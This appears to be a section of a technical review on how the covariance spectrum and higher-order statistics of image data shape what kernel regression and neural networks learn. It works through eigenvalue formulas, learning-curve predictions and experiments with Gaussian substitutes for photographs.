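Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by comparing it with the training inputs. The kernel $K(x,x')$ is a fixed measure of similarity, such as the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ of width $\sigma$. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities,

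$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad a = (\mathbf{K} + \delta I)^{-1}y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ contains the similarities between training inputs, $y$ contains their labels and $\delta$ is a small constant that limits fitting to noise. Finding the weights only requires solving linear equations.

Very wide neural networks can behave in almost the same way. With a suitable scaling of the initial weights, each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Training then amounts to regression with a kernel called the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the architecture. For fully connected networks, this kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs in the same way does not change its value.

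Every kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, so the target function splits into separate components, $h = \sum_i v_i\phi_i$. With unlimited data, each step of gradient descent in the lazy regime multiplies the remaining error in component $i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A component whose eigenvalue is ten times larger therefore takes about a tenth as many steps to learn.

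The eigenvalues also determine what kernel regression learns from a limited number of examples. According to an approximation that Karkada and colleagues take from earlier work, regression on $n$ examples recovers a share $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of component $i$. The threshold $\kappa$ is the solution of

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the shares add up to exactly $n$. The number of examples therefore acts as a budget, and the components with the largest eigenvalues use it up first. More examples lower $\kappa$ and bring smaller components within reach. With noiseless labels, the expected squared error on new inputs is approximately

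$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i \big(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\big)^2}\;\sum_i \Big(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\Big)^2 v_i^2 .$$

The error is small if the target's large coefficients $v_i$ belong to eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

### From variances to eigenvalues

Finding eigenvalues usually means building a large matrix of similarities and decomposing it numerically. Karkada and colleagues replaced this step with a formula. They approximate the kernel by a power series in the inner product of the two inputs,

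$$K(x,x') \approx \sum_{\ell \ge 0} \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell,$$

and let $z_i$ be the input's coordinate along the $i$-th principal direction, divided by its standard deviation. The eigenfunctions are then approximately products of the Hermite polynomials that also define the information exponent. If a product has order $\alpha_i$ in $z_i$, and its total degree is $|\alpha| = \sum_i\alpha_i$, its eigenvalue is

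$$\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i \gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

The eigenvalue is a coefficient that depends on the degree, multiplied by the variance of each direction used, with each variance raised to the power of the order in that direction.

A single Gaussian input $x$ of variance $\gamma$ shows where this comes from. A Gaussian kernel whose width $\sigma$ is much larger than the spread of the data is approximately an inner product of the features $1,\ x/\sigma,\ x^2/(\sqrt2\,\sigma^2), \ldots$, each much smaller on average than the one before. So the first eigenfunction is almost constant and the second is almost proportional to $x$. The $x^2$ feature is not orthogonal to the constant, and subtracting its constant component leaves a multiple of $x^2 - \gamma$, the second Hermite polynomial. This is approximately the third eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is about $(\gamma/\sigma^2)^2$,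 the square of the eigenvalue for $x$.

In the next example, two principal directions have variances 0.3 and 0.001, and all the coefficients $c_\ell$ equal one. The last column gives the share that kernel regression learns when $\kappa = 0.01$.

| Feature | Eigenvalue | Share learned |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.3 | 97% |
| $z_1^2 - 1$ | 0.09 | 90% |
| $z_1^3 - 3z_1$ | 0.027 | 73% |
| $z_2$ | 0.001 | 9% |
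| $z_1z_2$ | 0.0003 | 3% |
| $z_2^2 - 1$ | 0.000001 | 0.01% |

The regression learns the quadratic feature of the first direction long before the linear feature of the second. It even learns the fifth-order polynomial in $z_1$, which has an eigenvalue of 0.0024, before it learns $z_2$.

When the spectrum is flat, the order in which features are learned depends only on their degree. If each of $d$ directions has variance $1/d$, every feature of degree $k$ has an eigenvalue of order $d^{-k}$. There are on the order of $d^k$ such features, and none has a much larger eigenvalue than the others, so learning one takes on the order of $d^k$ examples. When the spectrum is uneven, some high-degree features can be learned before low-degree ones.

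Karkada and colleagues proved their formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, one where the kernel is a very wide Gaussian and one where the coefficients $c_\ell$ fall off very quickly. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, independently proved upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that match the product of variances up to constant factors.

### Predicting learning curves on photographs

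Photographs are not Gaussian, so the formula might not work for them. Karkada and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-5m, SVHN's photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those they computed numerically.

To predict the error on a real task, Karkada and colleagues also needed the target's coefficients $v_i$. They estimated these from 80,000 labelled images by measuring how strongly the labels correlate with each of about 30,000 leading polynomials. The polynomials overlap slightly on data that are not exactly Gaussian, so the researchers first removed from each one the part that earlier ones already covered. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even digits from odd ones in SVHN. The predicted curves of error against number of examples closely followed the measured ones.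 For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the method predicted the number of examples needed as well as how that number grows. The prediction failed when the researchers assumed a flat spectrum instead.

This partly avoids the problem with measuring low-order structure in photographs, where there are billions of possible terms. A kernel trained on tens of thousands of images can learn only a small fraction of those terms, and the spectrum indicates which ones. But the method still needs many labels, so it cannot predict how hard a task will be before anyone has labelled data for it.

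Karkada and colleagues found three ways to break the prediction:

- The kernel can be too narrow. The coefficients $c_\ell$ then fall off too slowly for each degree to dominate the next, and the formula gives the wrong eigenvalues.
- The effective dimension can be too low. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|/\sigma}$, and the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network fit the power series only if all inputs have nearly the same length, which for Gaussian data requires a high effective dimension. About 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. The smoother Gaussian kernel does not have this problem.
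- The data can be too far from Gaussian. Agreement was best on CIFAR-10, worse on SVHN, worse still on handwritten digits and poorest on a table of mushroom characteristics. More complex images gave better predictions, probably because each principal coordinate adds up many pixel values.

The second condition affects how to interpret the results, because Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances and scaled all images to the same length before making predictions for the Laplace and neural tangent kernels. For the Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, the eigenvalues matched the predictions without this preparation. The researchers have no precise measure of how close to Gaussian a dataset must be.

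### The order in which trained networks learn

A network outside the lazy regime changes its features during training, so kernel theory need not apply to it. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units on polynomials of Gaussian data and of CIFAR-5m images, and confirmed that the first-layer weights shifted towards the directions that the target used. The networks still learned the polynomials in the order of the kernel eigenvalues, but the differences in speed were smaller. Training time was proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, rather than the $\lambda^{-1}$ expected in the lazy regime. In the worked example, the linear feature of the second direction would take about 9.5 times as long to learn as the quadratic feature of the first, instead of 90 times.

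Each network in this experiment learned a single polynomial, not a set of class labels. The results therefore do not cover targets such as the staircase, in which finding one variable makes the next easier to find, an effect that a product of variances cannot predict.

### When kernels nearly match networks

On some image tasks, kernels perform almost as well as networks, even though theorists have proved that networks can be far better. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explained this with the shape of the input distribution. In their model, the label depends on only $d_0$ of $d$ directions. Those $d_0$ directions each have variance $r^2$, and all the others have variance one. They proved that kernel regression needs slightly more than $D^\ell$ examples to learn a target of degree $\ell$, where

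$$D = \max(d_0,\ d/r^2).$$

Suppose a target of degree four depends on only 16 directions of a 1,024-dimensional input. If all variances are equal, $D = 1{,}024$ and the kernel needs about $10^{12}$ examples. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the others, $D = 16$ and about 65,000 examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. The kernel then does as well as it would if the input contained only the 16 relevant directions.

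A network can find those directions itself, so it gains less from a favourable spectrum. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the error of the best network of a given size does not depend on $r$. This result covers only what networks can express. In their experiments, trained networks did get worse as $r$ fell, though more slowly than the kernels.

They also ran two experiments on real images that separate the spectrum from its relation to the label. In the first, they added noise to the fine detail of Fashion-MNIST training and test images. This made the spectrum flatter but left the broad shapes intact. Kernel accuracy dropped rapidly, while a two-layer network that started at a similar accuracy lost much less.

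In the second experiment, they replaced the coarse part of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. The spectrum stayed nearly the same, but the directions of largest variance no longer contained information about the label. As they replaced more of the image, the kernels again got worse much faster than the networks, both on Fashion-MNIST and with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Kernels on images therefore depend on the directions of large variance containing information about the label, and networks depend on this too, but less.

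Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, studied whitening, which flattens the spectrum by rescaling the data so that every principal direction has the same variance. They proved that a model with a fully connected first layer can generalise only by using the inner products between inputs. Whitening the training and test images together makes every image perpendicular to every other if there are no more images than pixel values per image. A test image of a frog is then no closer to the training frogs than to the training trucks, so the model can do no better than guess. With more images, the damage is only partial. In experiments, whitening also harmed generalisation in several architectures, including some that do not meet the conditions of the proof. Some training methods that rescale each step by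 the curvature of the loss had a similar effect, although milder versions of them trained faster and sometimes improved generalisation.

### A favourable spectrum and an indifferent label

*Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) calculates how closely the label has to follow the spectrum for kernel regression to benefit. The inputs are Gaussian, and the variance along direction $j$ falls as $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The target's coefficient for a term that uses directions $i_1,\dots,i_m$ falls as $(i_1\cdots i_m)^{-\omega}$, so a larger $\omega$ means the label depends more on the directions of largest variance.

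The kernel can learn the terms of degree $m$ from about $d^{\,m(1-\alpha)}$ examples if $\omega$ is above one half, but still needs $d^m$ if $\omega$ is below one half, however uneven the spectrum. With 1,000 inputs, quadratic terms and $\alpha = 0.5$, it needs about a thousand examples in the first case and a million in the second. The threshold is one half because the squared coefficients fall as $1/i$ at that value. If they fall faster, a fixed number of leading directions accounts for most of the target, even as the number of inputs grows.

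A direct calculation for the five-bit parity shows the same effect. We rescale the 128 bits so that their variances add up to one, and use the kernel $e^{x\cdot x'}$, for which every $c_\ell$ equals one. The parities are then exact eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalue of each is close to the product of the variances of its bits. The budget equation gives the number of examples the kernel needs to learn half of the target.

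| Where the variance is | Eigenvalue of the parity | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all bits | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | about 190 million |
| 90% in the five relevant bits | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 650 |
| 90% in five irrelevant bits | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | about 620 million |

The last two rows have the same spectrum. Putting the large variance in bits that do not affect the parity makes the parity harder to learn than a flat spectrum does. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues is an extreme case, since randomising the labels made generalisation impossible without changing the spectrum of the photographs.

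Real labels seem to follow the spectrum to a considerable degree. Karkada and colleagues observed that natural targets tend to concentrate on the leading polynomials. This agrees with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that kernels performed worse when they removed the coarse part of each image.

### First-layer weights follow the data, whatever the labels

The spectrum also shapes the weights of trained networks. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* proves that if the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are random, and the initial weights favour no direction, then the covariance of the first-layer weights after training has the same principal directions as the data.

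The proof uses symmetry. Mirroring the inputs along one principal direction does not change their distribution or the statistics of the initial weights and random labels. The trained weights are therefore as likely as their mirror image, so their components along different principal directions are uncorrelated on average.

Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed approximately this alignment with both random and real labels. The alignment also affected later learning. A network that has trained on random labels often learns a new set of images faster, and drawing a new network's first-layer filters at random from the learned covariance reproduced nearly all of this gain in a simple network. In another test, computing the starting weights of three convolutional layers from the principal directions of the data, without any prior training, raised test accuracy after 100 steps from 31%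 to 40%, and after 1,000 steps from 53% to 56%.

The weights do not simply copy the data's variances. As the variance along a direction increases, the size of the weights in that direction first rises and then falls. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, derived a formula that can account for this shape. For a simple linear convolutional network that starts with small weights, the typical size of the filters along direction $i$ after $t$ steps is proportional to

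$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\gamma_i)^t}{\sqrt{\gamma_i}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of small image patches along that direction. Early in training, or for small variances, this grows as $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$. Once training has gone on long enough for a given direction, it becomes $1/\sqrt{\gamma_i}$, which cancels out the differences in variance. The filters are largest where $\gamma_i$ is about $1.26/(\eta t)$, and this peak moves to finer detail as training continues.

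When the number of steps was fitted, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.9 or more with the filters of standard nonlinear networks, including networks trained on ImageNet. Real and random labels led to nearly the same profile. Chowers and Weiss attribute this to the very weak correlation between the label and any single component of a small patch. Weak correlations can still add up, since the linear patch classifiers beat chance. When Chowers and Weiss constructed labels that depended strongly on one component, the profile no longer matched the one for random labels.

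The alignment also appears when the label is random, so it is not evidence that the label follows the spectrum. A deep network also doesn't need the alignment to perform well. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random initial values, accuracy hardly changed because later layers could compensate.

### What a rotation-invariant kernel leaves out

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the inner products between images unchanged, so it does not change the predictions of a rotation-invariant kernel. The formula of Karkada and colleagues therefore cannot explain why scrambling reduced the accuracy of Deza and colleagues' convolutional network so much. Convolutional networks have their own kernels in the lazy regime, but these depend on how the pixels are arranged, so the formula does not cover them.

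A kernel also cannot change its features to suit the target. On fair bits, where the spectrum is flat, a network can learn the three-bit staircase from far fewer examples than any method with fixed features. Gradient-based learning therefore does not require an uneven spectrum, even though an uneven spectrum makes a large difference to kernels.

The formula uses only the covariance of the images, so it gives the same eigenvalues for photographs as for Gaussian noise with the same covariance. This approximation is often accurate enough for kernels on complex images. Deep networks that learn their own features may also use statistics that such noise lacks.

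## Beyond covariance: what higher-order statistics add

Gaussian noise can have the same mean and covariance as a collection of photographs and still not look like a photograph. Researchers make this noise by computing the mean and covariance of the photographs' pixel values, then drawing random images from the Gaussian distribution with those statistics. The noise has broad areas of light and dark, as photographs do, but no sharp edges or objects.

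Fourier analysis shows what covariance misses. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). When many waves change from dark to light at the same place, they form an edge. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, note that if images have the same statistics at every position, the amplitudes determine the covariance and the phases contain the remaining information. Gaussian noise with this property has random phases, so its waves don't line up. A picture with the amplitudes of a snake photograph and the phases of a bird photograph looks like a noisy bird.

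Variables can depend on each other in ways that their covariance doesn't show. For example, if the product of three fair $\pm 1$ bits is always $+1$, any two of them determine the third. But each bit averages zero and any two are independent, so the mean and covariance are the same as for three independent bits. The same is true if the product is always $-1$, so the two classes of a three-bit parity have identical means and covariances. More generally, the classes of a $k$-bit parity differ only in statistics of order $k$ or higher.

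### Training on substitutes for photographs

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) fitted a separate Gaussian to each class of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on images drawn from these ten Gaussians and tested it on real photographs. No distribution can match the data up to the third or fourth order and contain nothing of higher order, so for substitutes beyond the Gaussian they used images from two kinds of generative network, which reproduce some of the higher-order statistics.

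| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matches training on photographs |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | about 50 |
| One generative adversarial network per class | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model (CIFAR-5m) | about 2,000 |

The Gaussian images were an adequate substitute for photographs during less than a thousandth of the full training run of about 78,000 steps. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) report an eventual loss of accuracy of up to 65 percentage points, depending on the network. Part of this loss may come from training on noise and testing on photographs, rather than from missing information about the classes.

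Other deep convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. A simple two-layer network was a partial exception. In the long run it did better when trained on the Gaussian images than on images from the adversarial networks, perhaps because the Gaussian images match the mean and covariance more precisely.

A single artificial neuron shows the order in which training uses these statistics. Refinetti and colleagues trained one on two classes of points that a straight line can separate perfectly. Its weights first turned towards $m$, the difference between the class means. They then turned towards $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. This direction gives less weight to features that vary a lot within each class. Finally, fourth-order statistics pushed the weights towards the direction that separates the classes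 perfectly. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the statistics that determined its direction changed without the neuron's rule becoming more complex.

### Testing on substitutes during training

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on substitutes at many points during training. If a network relies only on means and covariances, it should classify noise with the mean and covariance of a class as that class. It should also change its answer when a photograph of one class is edited to have the mean and covariance of another, even if people still recognise the original object.

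Early in training, networks passed both tests to a considerable degree. After about 1,000 steps, a modern convolutional network classified edited CIFAR-10 images according to their new statistics more than 40% of the time. A network that ignored the edit would do so less than 10% of the time. Sensitivity to the mean alone peaked earlier and at a lower level. For some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real images.

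Later in training, accuracy on the substitutes fell, often below chance. It fell little for handwritten digits, because their mean and covariance are enough to produce recognisable digits. The CIFAR-10 substitutes look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. Network size made little difference.

The peak at 1,000 steps is consistent with the 50 steps of the earlier experiment, because a network can start to use higher-order statistics while it is still becoming more sensitive to the covariance. Belrose and colleagues also raised the step size gradually over the first 2,000 steps of most runs, which slows early learning.

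They extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of short token sequences correspond to these statistics, with single-token frequencies matching the mean and pair frequencies matching second-order statistics. They tested language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights on random text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' error on this text fell for roughly the first 64 to 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again, in larger models to below its earlier low, probably because the models had learned to estimate the frequencies from the preceding text.

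### Local filters from non-Gaussian images

Higher-order statistics can also change what a network learns even when the covariance is enough for the task. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) built artificial 28-by-28-pixel images by passing smooth Gaussian noise through a function that flattens high and low values, which produces patches with sharp edges. The two classes of images differed in how far the correlations between pixels extended.

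A fully connected network with 100 hidden units reached over 98% accuracy. About half of its units had become local filters, with large weights only in a small region of the image. In larger networks, these filters together covered the whole image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The same network trained on Gaussian images that matched the covariance of each original class was only slightly less accurate, but it developed no local filters. Its weights formed waves across the whole image.

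A simplified model with one hidden unit shows why. Averaged over the data, its weights $w$ change at the rate

$$\dot w = a\,Cw + b\,T(w,w,w),$$

where $C$ is the covariance, $T$ is the fourth-order cumulant, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that depend on the unit's current state. A cumulant is the part of a statistic that lower orders do not account for, so $T$ is zero for Gaussian inputs. The covariance of these images treats each Fourier wave separately, and with only the first term, training leaves a few waves that fill the image. The second term links the waves and concentrates the weights in one place. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted it from the equation, the local filter disappeared. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives the learning dynamics of one nonlinear neuron more fully and finds that the predictions extend to networks with many neurons.

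These results show that data can produce locality in a network that does not have it built in. However, fully connected networks trained to classify real images do not develop local filters on their own. Too little data may be one reason. One of the successful experiments used 40 million training images of 400 pixels each, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

### The cost of a direction the covariance hides

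Székely and colleagues studied how many examples it takes to learn from higher-order statistics alone. In their task, one class consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. The other class is identical except along one hidden direction, where the input is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta}\,g + z}{\sqrt{1+\beta}},$$

with $g$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $z$ Gaussian. For $\beta = 10$, the values form two clumps around $-0.95$ and $+0.95$, but their mean is still zero and their variance one. The first difference between the classes is in the fourth-order cumulant, $\mathbb{E}[x^4] - 3$ for a variable with these two properties. It is zero for the Gaussian class and about $-1.65$ for the other.

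For comparison, they used a task in which the hidden direction has a larger variance, so it is visible in the covariance. They also tested random features, a method that trains only a network's output weights and behaves much like a kernel. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) added the case of a single neuron that uses each example once. The table gives the number of examples needed, up to constant factors.

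| Learner | Direction visible in the covariance | Direction visible only from fourth order |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | $d$ | $d$ |
| Polynomial-time algorithms (conjectured limit) | $d$ | $d^2$ |
| Two-layer networks (experiments) | $d$ | $d^2$ |
| Random features | $d^2$ | still at chance with $d^2$ |
| Single neuron, each example used once | $d\log^2 d$ | $d^3$ |

With $d = 128$ inputs, $d^2$ is about 16,000 and $d^3$ is about two million. Random features fail on the harder task because they can fit only quadratic functions with $d^2$ examples, and separating the classes takes a polynomial of degree four. The usual rule for kernels on inputs with a flat spectrum suggests they would need on the order of $d^4$ examples.

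The single neuron needs about $d^3$ examples for the same reason as with a target of information exponent 4.

### Why photographs are learned faster

When networks are trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, their error declines smoothly. If higher-order statistics always took this long to learn, the error should stop falling for long periods once the networks have learned what they can from the covariance. Bardone and Goldt proposed that directions visible in the covariance help networks find those visible only in higher-order statistics.

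In their model, one class has extra variance along a direction $u$ and two clumps along another direction $v$. A Gaussian number $\lambda$ sets how far an input extends along $u$, and a random sign $\nu$ selects its clump along $v$. Let $\alpha_u$ and $\alpha_v$ be the overlaps of a neuron's weights with these directions. Early in training they grow approximately as

$$\dot\alpha_u = 2c_{20}\,\alpha_u + c_{11}\,\alpha_v, \qquad \dot\alpha_v = c_{11}\,\alpha_u + 4c_{04}\,\alpha_v^3.$$

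If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are independent, $c_{11}$ is zero and $\alpha_v$ grows only through its own cube. With 128 inputs, $\alpha_v$ starts near 0.09, so its cube is about 0.0007. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are positively correlated, for example because $\nu$ is the sign of $\lambda$, the growing overlap with $u$ makes $\alpha_v$ grow too. The neuron then learns both directions from slightly more than $d$ examples. This resembles the staircase targets, except that the link between the variables is in the inputs.

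The proof covers only the early search. A single neuron benefits only if its two initial overlaps have the same sign, which happens in half of all runs, but wide networks did not have this problem. In simulations with 128 inputs, a two-layer network began to use the higher-order statistics after about 10,000 steps with the correlation, compared with more than a million without it.

The correlation makes $v$ partly visible in the covariance. With the variances used in the simulation and perpendicular directions, the first principal direction has an overlap of about 0.29 with $v$. To see whether this accounts for the faster learning, Bardone and Goldt tested the trained network on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Its performance on them soon diverged from its performance on the real task, so it had learned more than the covariance. The covariance seems to help early in training, after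 which the network learns from the higher-order statistics.

Ricci and colleagues found that the spectrum can speed up learning even when it is the same in both classes. They first proved that if all $N$ directions have equal variance and only the phase of one wave distinguishes the classes, a neuron that uses each example once needs roughly $N^3$ steps. They then trained networks to tell photographs of cotton from photographs of lace under three conditions:

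- With the original images, learning was fast.
- When every amplitude was set to one, which flattens the spectrum, learning started much later.
- When the lace images had the amplitudes of the cotton images, only the phases distinguished the classes, but learning was again much faster than with a flat spectrum.

A ResNet-18 showed similar differences on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The proposed explanation is that variance amplifies the phase signal. If the informative wave has variance $\lambda$, the initial signal is about $\lambda^2/N^2$, so raising $\lambda$ from 1 to $\sqrt N$ increases the signal from $1/N^2$ to $1/N$. That should be enough for learning in little more than $N$ steps. This faster rate is a conjecture, and it requires the informative wave to be among those with large variance.

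The strong non-Gaussianity of real images may be another advantage. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) studies independent component analysis (ICA). This method looks for the most non-Gaussian directions in data and finds filters like those in the first layer of convolutional networks. The most popular ICA algorithm needs at least about $d^4$ examples on a simple synthetic model, but the strong non-Gaussianity of ImageNet images makes up for this. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) introduces synthetic data with adjustable cumulants and again finds that networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones.

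### Gaussian enough for which learner?

Karkada and colleagues say real images are often "Gaussian enough" for their kernel predictions, whereas the substitute experiments suggest that deep networks need the non-Gaussian part of the data. The two findings concern different learners and different stages of training.

| Learner and data | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernels on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and small ImageNet images | Final test error | Gaussian formula predicts it closely |
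| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | First 50 steps | Gaussian substitute gives the same accuracy |
| Deep networks on CIFAR-10 | End of training | Gaussian substitute costs up to 65 points |
| Two-layer network on artificial images with edges | End of training | Gaussian substitute costs little accuracy but removes local filters |

The two approaches also treat different distributions as Gaussian. Refinetti and colleagues made each class Gaussian, which removes every difference between classes beyond the mean and covariance. The kernel theory approximates all the images together as Gaussian and uses real labelled images to measure how the label depends on them. In a parity problem, the bits are independent across the whole dataset, so they have no higher-order dependences, but the product of the relevant bits is fixed within each class. Similarly, images as a whole can be close to Gaussian even when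 their classes differ in more than mean and covariance.

### Should correlations carry the explanation?

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that explanations of deep learning should rely more on such statistics and less on restrictions on what networks can compute. Classical learning theory allows any data distribution, so its guarantees are too weak to be useful for networks flexible enough to fit almost anything. Batterman and Woodward agree with Sterkenburg and colleagues that a preference for simple functions solves this problem only if such functions suit the data.

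Batterman and Woodward compare image classification to predicting how well a composite material conducts heat. If the material consists of equal layers of an insulator with diffusivity 1 and a conductor with diffusivity 100, its effective diffusivity is 50.5 along the layers and about 2 across them. The proportions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the arrangement. Correlation functions describe such arrangements by recording how the values at two, three or more points depend on each other. Batterman and Woodward argue that, similarly, correlations between pairs of pixels can help separate an object from its background, but telling a dog from a cat takes correlations among more pixels.

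The power-law spectrum of image datasets, which they take as a sign that higher-order statistics matter, does not support this conclusion. A spectrum depends only on the covariance, and the correlated Gaussian data in the study they cite have the same spectrum. Photographs of a New Jersey forest are better evidence, because their distribution of contrast had more extreme values than a Gaussian and kept its shape when researchers averaged blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels.

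A referee raised a more basic objection, that any property of the data that matters for learning can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions a network effectively uses. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues is a partial answer, because it changed only the labels. Conversely, correlations alone cannot explain why, on the task of Székely and colleagues, two-layer networks succeed with $d^2$ examples while random features do no better than chance, since both receive data with the same correlations.

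The proposal also needs to specify which correlations matter, since an image's pixels have far too many to estimate them all. Refinetti and colleagues suspect that networks use only a small part of the higher-order statistics. In their experiments, networks trained on the two generative substitutes continued to match networks trained on photographs long after those trained on the Gaussian substitute had stopped doing so, even though the generative substitutes probably do not reproduce CIFAR-10's third- and fourth-order statistics exactly.
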